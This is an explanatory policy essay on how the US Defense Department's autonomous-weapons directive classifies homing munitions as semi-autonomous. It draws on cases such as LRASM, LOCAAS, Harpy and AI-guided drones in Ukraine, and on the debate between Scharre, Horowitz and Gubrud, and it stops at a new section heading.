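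Taken literally, a duty to maximize the odds would rule out firing whenever waiting could improve them. The 2023 glossary rules out a similar reading of another phrase, "minimizing the probability and consequences of failure". Under its entry for failure, this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets". The entry does not mention the clause on homing munitions, but it is the best guide to what the drafters meant. It too gives no figure for what is acceptable.

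The word "targets" is also ambiguous, though less obviously, because the glossary does not define it by itself. If it means anything the seeker might accept, a ferry near the selected frigate is a target, and the procedures have to deal with it. If it means only things that armed forces might want to attack, the frigate is the only target in an area that holds both ships. The first reading is much more sensible, because the directive's stated purpose is to reduce unintended engagements, which include the use of force against any person or object that nobody meant to attack. The drafters could have removed the doubt by writing "objects" instead.

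The condition applies only "when the seeker activates". That is the right moment for a seeker that comes on close to its target and locks on within seconds. But if a missile keeps searching, the area it has covered after a minute may be very different from the area in front of it when the radar came on. The missile that hit the *Moonlight* seems to have kept searching. Hezbollah is not bound by a Pentagon directive, but a US missile could do the same, and an area that was clear at activation would not have protected the *Moonlight*.

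Another rule in the directive partly fills this gap. Both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A missile without a data link cannot receive that input, so it must end the attack, for instance by destroying itself, as the early Harpoons did when they found no target.

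Finally, an operator must have selected the targets. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so a computer's choice does not qualify, but it does not specify how much the person has to know. Someone who has tracked a frigate for an hour has selected a target, but on the face of it, someone who approved coordinates that a staff officer or a program supplied has too.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

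The clause hardly changed between the 2012 and 2023 versions, though the definitions and rules around it changed more. The 2012 version has "a human operator" and the 2023 version has "an operator", but the meaning is the same because both glossaries define an operator as a person.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | Used without a definition | A discrete group; a class or type of target does not count |
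| Target selection | The "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target "for engagement" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Minimizing failures | Not explained | Reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels |
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages something operators did not intend to attack | Force against something commanders or operators did not intend to attack |
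| Lost communications on an uncrewed platform | The weapon must not attack targets that nobody selected beforehand | No separate rule |

The most important addition in the 2023 text for homing munitions is the definition of a specific target group. The examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. The definition expressly excludes a general class or a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". This rules out an argument that an official could have made under the 2012 text, that all the enemy's tanks of one model were a specific group and that a missile sent to find any of them was semi-autonomous.

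The new wording on target selection is harder to interpret. Determining that something is to be attacked sounds like a commander's decision, whereas identifying a target for attack sounds closer to what a seeker does when it compares several echoes with a stored profile and follows one of them. On that reading, a homing missile performs some target selection of its own whenever more than one object matches the profile. The drafters evidently thought that some munitions do, because the directive applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". But they also listed "identifying potential targets" among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The two passages are compatible only if identifying a potential target differs from identifying a target for attack. For a missile that attacks whatever it identifies, that difference depends on what a person decided before launch.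 Critics who regard the category as a loophole begin their argument with this problem.

The causes of "failure" in the glossary include human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield, as well as broken equipment. If chaff diverts a missile into a container ship, that is a failure even though the seeker worked as designed.

The *Jagvivek* case was clearly an unintended engagement, since nobody in the US Navy meant to attack an Indian freighter. The definition is harder to apply when a crew choose the wrong object. The crew of the *Vincennes* meant to hit the aircraft they fired at, but no US commander had intended to attack an airliner, and the definition does not make clear whether such a mistake counts. It also excludes harm to bystanders that the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, because it counts only unacceptable levels of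 collateral damage as unintended.

The 2023 revision's main deletion was the rule on lost communications. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or boat "must be designed" so that it would not select and attack targets by itself if its link failed. Under the 2023 text, a weapon intended to do so after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The old rule was stricter in one respect, because it applied to the weapon's design whatever its users intended.

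Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) on the day of the release that the revision was "not a major policy change". Another Breaking Defense article reaches much the same conclusion. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The new definition of a target group does, however, restrict a missile sent to look for any ship of a certain type, because the missile's sponsors can no longer easily describe it as semi-autonomous.

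### What the classification exempts a weapon from

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Weapons that are only semi-autonomous are exempt from both reviews.

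Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly defensive systems that an operator supervises. Horowitz's example of long-standing autonomy in weapons is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. If too many missiles are approaching, an operator can switch it to a mode in which an algorithm selects and fires at them. The exemption covers such guns because they defend a crewed ship against objects, under supervision, when time is short. It does not cover a missile that searches for ships far away.

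Semi-autonomous weapons face few obstacles under the directive's flow chart. Officials first determine whether the weapon already has approval or is meant for use only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If either is true, they go straight to the ordinary process for buying weapons.

A munition classified as semi-autonomous avoids some searching questions. Before an autonomous weapon enters development, the three officials must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". This requirement matters most for a missile that locks on after launch, and the Department of Defense added it only in 2023. For an anti-ship missile, the officials would have to ask how old the position reports will be, how much other shipping will be present and what the seeker will accept as a target. Before the weapon enters service, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly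 enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Several duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well:

- The service must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and test again after changes.
- It must write TTPs, review them periodically, and certify that operators have learned the system's abilities and limits.
- Lawyers must review the purchase or modification of the weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.
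- Acquisition rules must require a record of why the weapon does not need senior review. Officials should document this before formal development and again before the weapon enters service.

The written classification is a useful safeguard because it commits the service to a stated use, but it is internal. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, though the directive provides for this only when the service or agency asks. The people who want the weapon therefore make the first judgment about how much scrutiny it will get.

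Commanders then have to use the weapon consistently with its testing, its tactics, techniques and procedures, and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They need specific approval under the senior review to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exempt categories.

### One missile, two uses

Suppose the US Navy has a missile whose radar seeker can recognise one class of enemy frigate. A patrol aircraft is tracking one of these frigates 100 kilometres from an American destroyer and reports no other ship within ten kilometres of it. The destroyer's crew enter the frigate's latest position, set the missile's radar to switch on late in the flight, and fire. This use is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected an individual target and the crew have followed procedures meant to leave only that ship in the acquisition area. It would still be semi-autonomous if a sister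 ship had approached unnoticed and the missile had hit it instead, but that would be an unintended engagement.

Now suppose the crew know only that frigates of this class are somewhere in a 100-by-100-kilometre area. At the traffic density in the worked example, the area would also hold about 20 other vessels on average. The crew program the missile to fly back and forth and attack the first frigate of this class it recognises. This use is autonomous because the missile selects the target. No operator has selected an individual ship, and a class of frigate is not a specific target group.

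The missile is the same in both cases. If the Navy plans for both uses from the start, the whole missile needs senior approval, because the rule covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If the Navy has approved it only for the first use, a captain may not try the second in wartime on his own authority. In cases of urgent military need, one of the senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not ban the second use. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it sets requirements for weapons and does not prohibit any particular one.

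The directive's text doesn't settle some cases between these two uses. One is the Harpoon fired along a bearing at a particular ship, where the worked example gave only a 14 per cent chance that the search strip held no other vessel. The crew have selected an individual target, so the use is semi-autonomous if their procedures maximize that probability, even though it is low. A numerical threshold would probably rule the shot out, but the directive sets none, so it treats the shot as the same kind of use as firing at a frigate alone on the ocean.

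Just Security describes a similar problem on land. Aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within a fixed area. Doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original decision to attack.

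The distances support that concern. In the 20 minutes before launch alone, a tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 13 kilometres in any direction, so the group could by then be spread over about 560 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank there cannot tell whether it belonged to the formation. If the brigade has good reason to believe that no other tanks or similar vehicles are in the area, the drones are still looking for the group that someone selected. Otherwise, they are attacking any tank in a large area, and the 2023 definition excludes targets selected only by type.

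### The policy changes of 2026

In April 2026, without a public announcement, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

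This is a forecast and does not change how the Pentagon classifies any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the forecast matters for the clause about homing munitions, which depends on an operator having selected the target. The directive allows systems to cue targets, so a program may point out a frigate to an operator who then decides to attack it. If the program starts the attack and a person only monitors it, it's doubtful that an operator has selected the target, even if the crew carefully clear the area around the frigate.

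On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and called for annual reviews after that. The update is to account for rapid advances in AI and ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention homing munitions or repeat the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does require AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. People cannot do this after launch if a missile has no data link. The requirement matters here only if the missile's seeker counts as AI, which is more likely for a new seeker trained on images than for a 1970s radar.

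The order came during a dispute over limits on the military's use of AI. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sought a contractual promise that its technology would not be used in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. If a contract with that promise used the directive's definitions, it would not stop the military from using the technology in a homing missile aimed at one selected ship.

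Congress was working on its own rules at the same time. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires, including operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of how a system selected its targets. If the requirement for a way to intervene applied to every homing munition, it would exclude missiles without an abort link. A munition that passes the current test on its TTPs alone would then need new equipment.

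The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be the most useful provision for homing missiles, because it could record cases where a missile locks on to the wrong object but falls harmlessly into the sea. It would give the Pentagon's testing office more work just as the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds.

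Researchers have proposed changes to the definitions. Just Security favours an update over a complete rewrite, and calls for the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a broader proposal to treat the software that combines sensor reports, selects targets and decides when to strike as a separate weapon system. A missile could then remain semi-autonomous while the software that chose its target came under review. This would address a real weakness, since the present clause takes the operator's choice as given, but it would not help a crew decide whether a ten-minute-old position is good enough. A clearer definition of the group would help more with that decision, and a rule on how old or uncertain the information may be would help most.

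The President's deadline was 3 September 2026. As of early December, no public report of a revised directive is known, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is therefore unknown whether the clause on homing munitions has been changed or removed, and the 2023 wording is the latest public version.

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that will use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new command for uncrewed systems. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and officials plan to discuss these with Congress by the end of December. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for writing tactics,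 techniques and procedures, training operators and arranging legal reviews. If the new command acquires its own homing munitions, a revised directive will have to specify whether the command also takes on those duties.

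## What changes when the munition can recognise targets itself?

Newer seekers can often tell a cruiser from a tanker, or a tank from a truck, although the US directive does not require a seeker to recognise anything. Armed forces can use this ability for two quite different purposes.

Target recognition can be used for filtering or for selection. In filtering, the crew fire at a frigate they have selected, and the seeker rejects the tankers and ferries near it. The missile searches the same water as it would without recognition, but with less danger to everyone else there. In selection, the crew send the missile to search a large area for any ship that matches its target profile, so the seeker's match replaces the crew's choice of an individual ship.

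Better recognition makes an attack safer only if the crew don't offset the whole gain by searching farther or firing on older information. A seeker that rejects 90 per cent of other vessels can search ten times the area covered by one that rejects none, without accepting more of them by mistake. A crew could then fire on a position report 32 minutes old with the same risk of attacking the wrong vessel as they previously had with a report ten minutes old.

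The two jobs also differ in what counts as a mistake. Hitting the sister ship of the selected frigate is an error, but it is a success for a missile sent to find any frigate of that class. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes the widespread assumption that people define the category even in this kind of search.

### LRASM: one ship among several

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin builds for US Navy fighters and Air Force bombers, does some of both. The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*, from early 2024, puts its range at 200 to 300 miles. At 900 kilometres an hour, a plausible speed for a missile of this kind, it would take 21 to 32 minutes to fly that far. A ship at 30 knots can move 20 to 30 kilometres in that time, so the missile needs a way to find it again.

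LRASM flies to the target area by satellite and inertial navigation. On the way, a receiver detects enemy radars, and the missile can change course to avoid them. Near the target it switches to an infrared seeker, which forms a picture of the ships ahead without sending out a signal that could warn them. Software compares what the seeker detects with parameters in a stored library, classifies each ship, and steers the missile towards the most vulnerable part of the ship it has matched. A data link sends the missile reports of new threats and allows several LRASMs to coordinate an attack.

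Early accounts emphasise recognition as a way to filter targets. In one test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a bomber sent the missile updates in flight, and the missile then found and verified a moving ship target by itself. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin LRASM in new test firing* describes a weapon intended to destroy specific targets within groups of ships while depending less on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS. Reducing that dependence gives up some of the safety that recognition provides. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) states more explicitly that the guidance software lets the missile work from less precise information about the target's position.

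If the missile can recognise targets itself, a crew can leave it to find one particular cruiser among its escorts. This should work best when the other ships look very different from the cruiser. A library of ship types does not help the missile distinguish the cruiser from another ship of the same type. Gubrud (2015) reports that the Pentagon classes LRASM as semi-autonomous, though he and other critics dispute the label.

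The Navy put the current version, LRASM 1.1, into service in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) still describes the data as too limited to judge whether the missile is effective. A further version, the C-3, was due to reach its first units between July and September 2026. It has a longer range, a better library of target ships, and a link that works beyond the horizon, which could help the crew correct for the target's movement during longer flights.

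The missile is also being fitted to more aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Capability and Integration* (2026) reports that a first series of flight tests on the F-35C, the Navy's stealth fighter, ended in April 2026. Those flights tested whether the aircraft can carry the missile, so they give no evidence about whether the seeker picks the right ship.

### LOCAAS: any launcher in the area

Nobody would have selected the individual vehicles that the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) attacked. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, traces the work to 1990 and an unpowered version. The later version was jet-powered and about 90 centimetres long. The crew loaded a route and a search area before the flight. The munition then scanned the ground with a laser radar, which measures the distance to many points and so records a vehicle's shape as well as its presence.

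Its software also chose the aim point and whether the warhead would produce a long rod to pierce armour, a slug for softer targets, or fragments for people in the open. According to Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System*, the munition searched a large area in tests for SA-8 and Scud-B missile launchers. It detected T-72 tanks and ignored them.

The software also filtered out the tanks, which were lawful targets that someone had ranked too low to be worth a munition. It could reject civilian vehicles in the same way, and Defense Update lists "non-combatant" among the categories it could ignore. But a Scud launcher is itself a large truck, so whether the software rejected a civilian lorry depended on how little the lorry resembled a launcher.

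The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2005, which Gubrud attributes to concerns about reliability, controllability and legality. By then the developers were adding a human operator. Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) describes a flight that October in which the munition covered more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and an operator redirected it on the way. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes a commercial satellite link that lets one operator monitor and control several munitions.

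A link like this largely answers the objection about control. It could also let an operator catch some of the software's errors, if the munition sent back a clear enough picture before it attacked. It would not make the software more reliable when the link was down.

### Harpy: any radar that matches

The Israeli Harpy can select its own target without machine learning or even a camera. It is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area and wait. Its seeker detects radar transmissions and compares them with a library of signals. When one matches, the munition dives on the source. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a newer drone, notes that Harpy has been in service since the 1990s.

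HARM and Harpy both home on radar signals, but in HARM's pre-briefed mode the crew fire at a radar they already know of. A Harpy crew choose the area and the kinds of signal without needing to know whether a radar is there, and the munition attacks whichever matching radar transmits first. Switching off the radar, as Yugoslav operators did against HARM, works less well against Harpy because it can wait for the radar to transmit again.

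Recognising targets by signal has an advantage over recognising them by appearance, because few civilian objects produce anything like a missile battery's radar signal by accident. Sari observes that automated weapons have so far mainly attacked things that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Harpy's targets are military by nature, but whether there are few civilians nearby depends on where its crew send it.

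Nobody appears to have published figures for how often Harpy attacks a wrong radar or misses a right one.

### Drones whose operator marks the target

Most drones with machine vision in the war between Russia and Ukraine leave much more of the target selection to a human than Harpy does. An operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the drone pointed at the marked object, so it can finish the attack even if the radio link fails. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider report of August 2026, calls this function "target lock". Its main purpose is to counter jamming, but a steep dive can also break the link by turning the drone's antenna away from its satellite.

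These drones lock on after launch, but a person sees the object at the moment of lock-on, much as a Javelin gunner does. The simplest versions do not need to recognise the object, because they only follow the marked patch of the image.

The TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a widely used module. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that it guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. By July 2026, an operator could mark a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, according to DroneXL (2026). A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36. The longer distance lets the operator hand over control before the jamming gets bad, but a vehicle looks half as wide on the screen at 1,000 metres as it does at 500, so it is harder to tell what it is.

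Russia has similar weapons, including the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the drone's developers say it strikes on its own after an operator has determined the target.

The software does not always stay on the right object. In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says that AI targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings. It has trouble with trees and has mistaken glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators double-check each automatic lock. A pilot in another brigade, which had tested such a system, told Euromaidan Press that it performed poorly when the vehicle was driving over rough ground. Newer software may have fixed some of these problems.

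The operator can double-check the lock only while still receiving a picture. The link is most likely to fail near the target, and once it does, nobody can notice if the lock slips from a truck to the tree beside it. Any harm is still limited to the area within a few hundred metres of an object that a person saw seconds earlier.

### Drones that search for a class of object

Other drones are given a category of target instead of a marked object. Developers train the software on thousands of images until it can recognise, for example, a "military truck" or a "person", as IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. An engineer can read and check the ship dimensions in LRASM's library or the radar frequencies in Harpy's. Software trained on images, however, accepts whatever resembles them closely enough, and its developers usually can't state in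 advance exactly what that includes.

The best documented type is the Russian V2U, in use since early 2025. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, reports that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer running decision-making software in recovered V2Us, and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. She concludes that operators had no control over them. The missing hardware shows that nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch, but it doesn't show how the drone picked its target, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no radio either. The software is better evidence of how the drone picked its target.

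On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

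The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, gives a more complicated reconstruction, based on accounts from Ukrainian officers and from specialists who examined the wreckage. Operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and on the last stretch, software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks selected the target. The drone then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

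If this account is right, a person selected the place and software selected the object, which McAuliffe calls partial autonomy. The recognition may have worked, since the drone failed at flying round a building. The three people who died were in danger as soon as someone sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, whichever tank the software picked.

Ukraine's long-range drones appear to divide the work in a similar way. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports an official description in which AI analyses live video on the final approach to identify military equipment. This division is much safer at an air base, where nearly everything large is military, than at a petrol station.

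Evidence of Ukrainian drones that search freely is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that, in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with nobody approving the attacks. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were pre-programmed in what seems to be the same episode, which would leave it unclear how far they chose their own targets.

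Ukraine officially says that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the official description of the long-range drones. A former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said that Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that could select targets by itself, though it was not in mass production.

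No reliable count exists for either side. McAuliffe thinks drones that use AI to recognise targets or guide themselves are a small percentage of the millions launched, and the share that search for a class of object must be smaller still. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's AI systems typically do not find, select and attack targets independently.

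In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, the software also ranked targets. According to InternetUA, a BAE Systems drone running Scaleout software found several objects on a test range, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. People also set the limits of the mission, and within those limits the software chose between vehicles.

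### What the tests measured

Developers have published few test results, and most come from people with an interest in the weapon.

| Weapon | Test conditions | Published result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCAAS, unpowered | One flight, released 1.8 km away; a Scud launcher among tank targets | Picked the launcher and would have hit it | The maker, in Warwick |
| LOCAAS, powered | Three free flights against ground vehicles | Found, identified and tracked vehicles | Savage and colleagues |
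| LRASM 1.1 | Four missiles at a moving ship target, March 2024, benign conditions | Can hit the target; number of hits not given | DOT&E |
| LRASM 1.1 | Seven missiles at a moving ship target, March 2025, harder conditions | Classified | DOT&E |
| TFL-1 | First ten launches | All ten hit | RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde |
| TFL-1 | Not stated | Two to four times as many hits as without it | The maker, in Defence Matters |
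| BAE drone with Scaleout software | One flight over a snow-covered range | Picked and hit an armoured vehicle | InternetUA |

The samples are small. A module with a true hit rate of only 74 per cent would score ten hits in ten launches one time in twenty, and one with a true success rate of 37 per cent would succeed in three flights out of three just as often. The effect of the claimed two- to fourfold gain depends on the success rate without the module. If that rate is one attack in five, the gain brings it to between 40 and 80 per cent. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data.

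These results are also mostly about hitting the target. The ten TFL-1 launches tested whether software could follow an object that an operator had already marked, so they provide no evidence about recognition. It is much harder to measure how often a weapon accepts the wrong object. Testers would need about 300 encounters with civilian lorries, and no mistakes, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a seeker wrongly accepts fewer than one in a hundred.

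Nobody can fire 300 missiles to test target recognition, so the LOCAAS developers carried the seeker on an aircraft in four "captive" flights and assessed the software using data withheld from its designers. This method is sound because designers can't tune software to images they have never had. Savage and colleagues mention a low rate of attacks on false targets among the munition's intended benefits, but their summary gives no figure.

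The other substitute is simulation, which the Navy uses for LRASM conditions that are hard to reproduce at sea. But DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, its assessment of the 2024 tests, calls for more realistic threats in live firings to give testers better data for checking the simulation. Until they have it, the simulation's results for bad weather or a resisting enemy rest partly on its designers' assumptions.

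### Why a good test result may not carry over

Recognition software scores how well the pattern a seeker detects matches the target profile. Gubrud points out that the score required for an attack can't be set at complete certainty, because the weapon would then never attack. Anything that changes the pattern changes the score, even if the object is the same.

Weather and the angle of approach can make a target look different from the training pictures. Rain or fog weakens an infrared picture, and a ship has a different outline from the bow than from the side. New terrain brings objects that were missing from the training pictures, such as Volkov's puddles, which a person would hardly think to include. The Swedish drone flew over snow, where a vehicle probably stands out better than it would under summer trees.

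The share of accepted vehicles that are real targets also depends on the mix of objects the munition flies over. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of missile launchers and 1 per cent of civilian lorries. In a desert with one launcher and ten lorries, about nine in ten of the vehicles it accepts will be launchers. Along a motorway with one launcher and 200 lorries, fewer than a third will be, even though the seeker is equally good in both places. A filter has the same problem, but a crew who have selected one vehicle can exclude most of the lorries by keeping the search area small, whereas a munition sent to search the whole motorway will fly over them all.

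The choice of objects in a test can therefore make a weapon seem better at recognising targets than it is. The unpowered LOCAAS told a Scud launcher from a tank, which is easier than telling the launcher from a heavy lorry of similar length. The published accounts of the LOCAAS flights mention no civilian vehicles.

Finally, enemies alter their equipment. Volkov says that Russian crews cover their guns with netting, branches and logs, and often lower and bury the barrels when they are not firing. Such disguises mostly make a seeker miss its target, but they endanger others if the weapon keeps searching, or if its users lower the required score to compensate.

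An enemy who knows what the software looks for can hide those features or build decoys that have them. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted and still readable. Investigators could use it to learn what the drone was searching for, and so could defenders. A decoy in an empty field would draw such drones away from people, but one beside a block of flats would draw them towards the residents.

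## Is there a real difference between choosing a target and finding it?

In autumn 2013 an American B-1 bomber launched an experimental version of LRASM off southern California. The crew directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it broke off contact with them. Three ships were ahead, and the missile struck one, a 260-foot unmanned freighter. Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, writes that the missile decided which ship to attack. If the testers had picked the freighter beforehand and given the missile a description of it, one could just as well say that people chose the ship and the missile found it.

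It matters which description is right because a weapon that only finds what a person chose is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

### The human decision

Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz tried to sharpen its wording in a 2015 paper. They call a weapon autonomous if it is meant to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". They avoid the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, because they expect that to lead to arguments about machine intelligence and free will. On this view, a seeker that compares several echoes and follows one is a means of carrying out a person's decision, much as a rudder is. They suggest "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as clearer names for the two kinds of weapon.

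Their best argument is that the HARM and the Harpy differ in how long they can search for a target. A HARM with a range of 90 kilometres flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours, and its seeker need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's. A pilot who fires a HARM with no particular radar in mind will probably waste it, so the missile is of little use until a person has chosen a target. A Harpy crew can launch before choosing a particular radar and leave the munition to search for one.

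The US military has behaved as if this difference were real. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* says it resisted autonomous weapons for many years and cancelled or phased out hunting weapons such as CAPTOR and LOCAAS. It kept buying homing missiles throughout. Mark Gubrud, the leading critic of Scharre and Horowitz, wrote the article to argue for a ban.

The fuel argument gets weaker as missiles fly farther. Scharre and Horowitz themselves class the anti-ship Tomahawk as a loitering munition, although it was a homing missile with a longer flight and a search pattern. Price also affects whether a military will launch without a known target. A navy will not fire an expensive missile at a patch of sea just in the hope of finding something, but an army with thousands of cheap drones might accept losing nine out of ten.

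### A signal and a score

Gubrud, a physicist, focuses on the end of the flight, when an anti-ship missile approaches a ship. The missile's only information about that ship is a score for how well a radar echo or an infrared image matches its database. The person who selected a frigate as the target is not there to confirm that this object is the frigate. Gubrud argues that treating it as the frigate is itself a lethal decision, and that the machine makes it. He draws on Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who take shadows for real things, with the crew's selected target as an idea of a ship and a shadow as the only thing the missile can aim at.

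Homing weapons differ from unguided projectiles in what they can do after a miss. A shell that misses a frigate nearly always hits water, but a homing missile can turn towards another ship, as the one that sank the *Moonlight* apparently did.

But machines can be left with much more to decide in some cases than in others. If the selected frigate is the only ship within 20 kilometres, the missile runs little risk of error in treating the echo ahead as the frigate, whereas a missile with a whole region to search is left to decide almost entirely for itself what to hit. Scharre and Horowitz could accept that machines make decisions, as Gubrud insists, and still hold that a person has made the important decision.

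Gubrud proposes a definition that avoids measuring the size of the decision, which he calls "autonomy without mystery". A weapon that operates without further human intervention is autonomous, even if it does exactly what its users wanted, which he says only means that "it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". A treaty would then list the kinds of autonomous weapon that states may keep. The treaty could leave out landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, which he says other treaties have addressed. It could allow automatic defences against incoming munitions, under human supervision and with limits on their range. He would ban LRASM and LOCAAS outright, and would never let an autonomous system seek a generic class of target.

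Scharre and Horowitz object that, under such a definition, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century, which would make the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replies that the fuss is about the future. In a March 2015 e-mail that Etopia News published, he wrote that an autonomous arms race had already begun and consisted almost entirely of weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous.

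### Roff and Crootof

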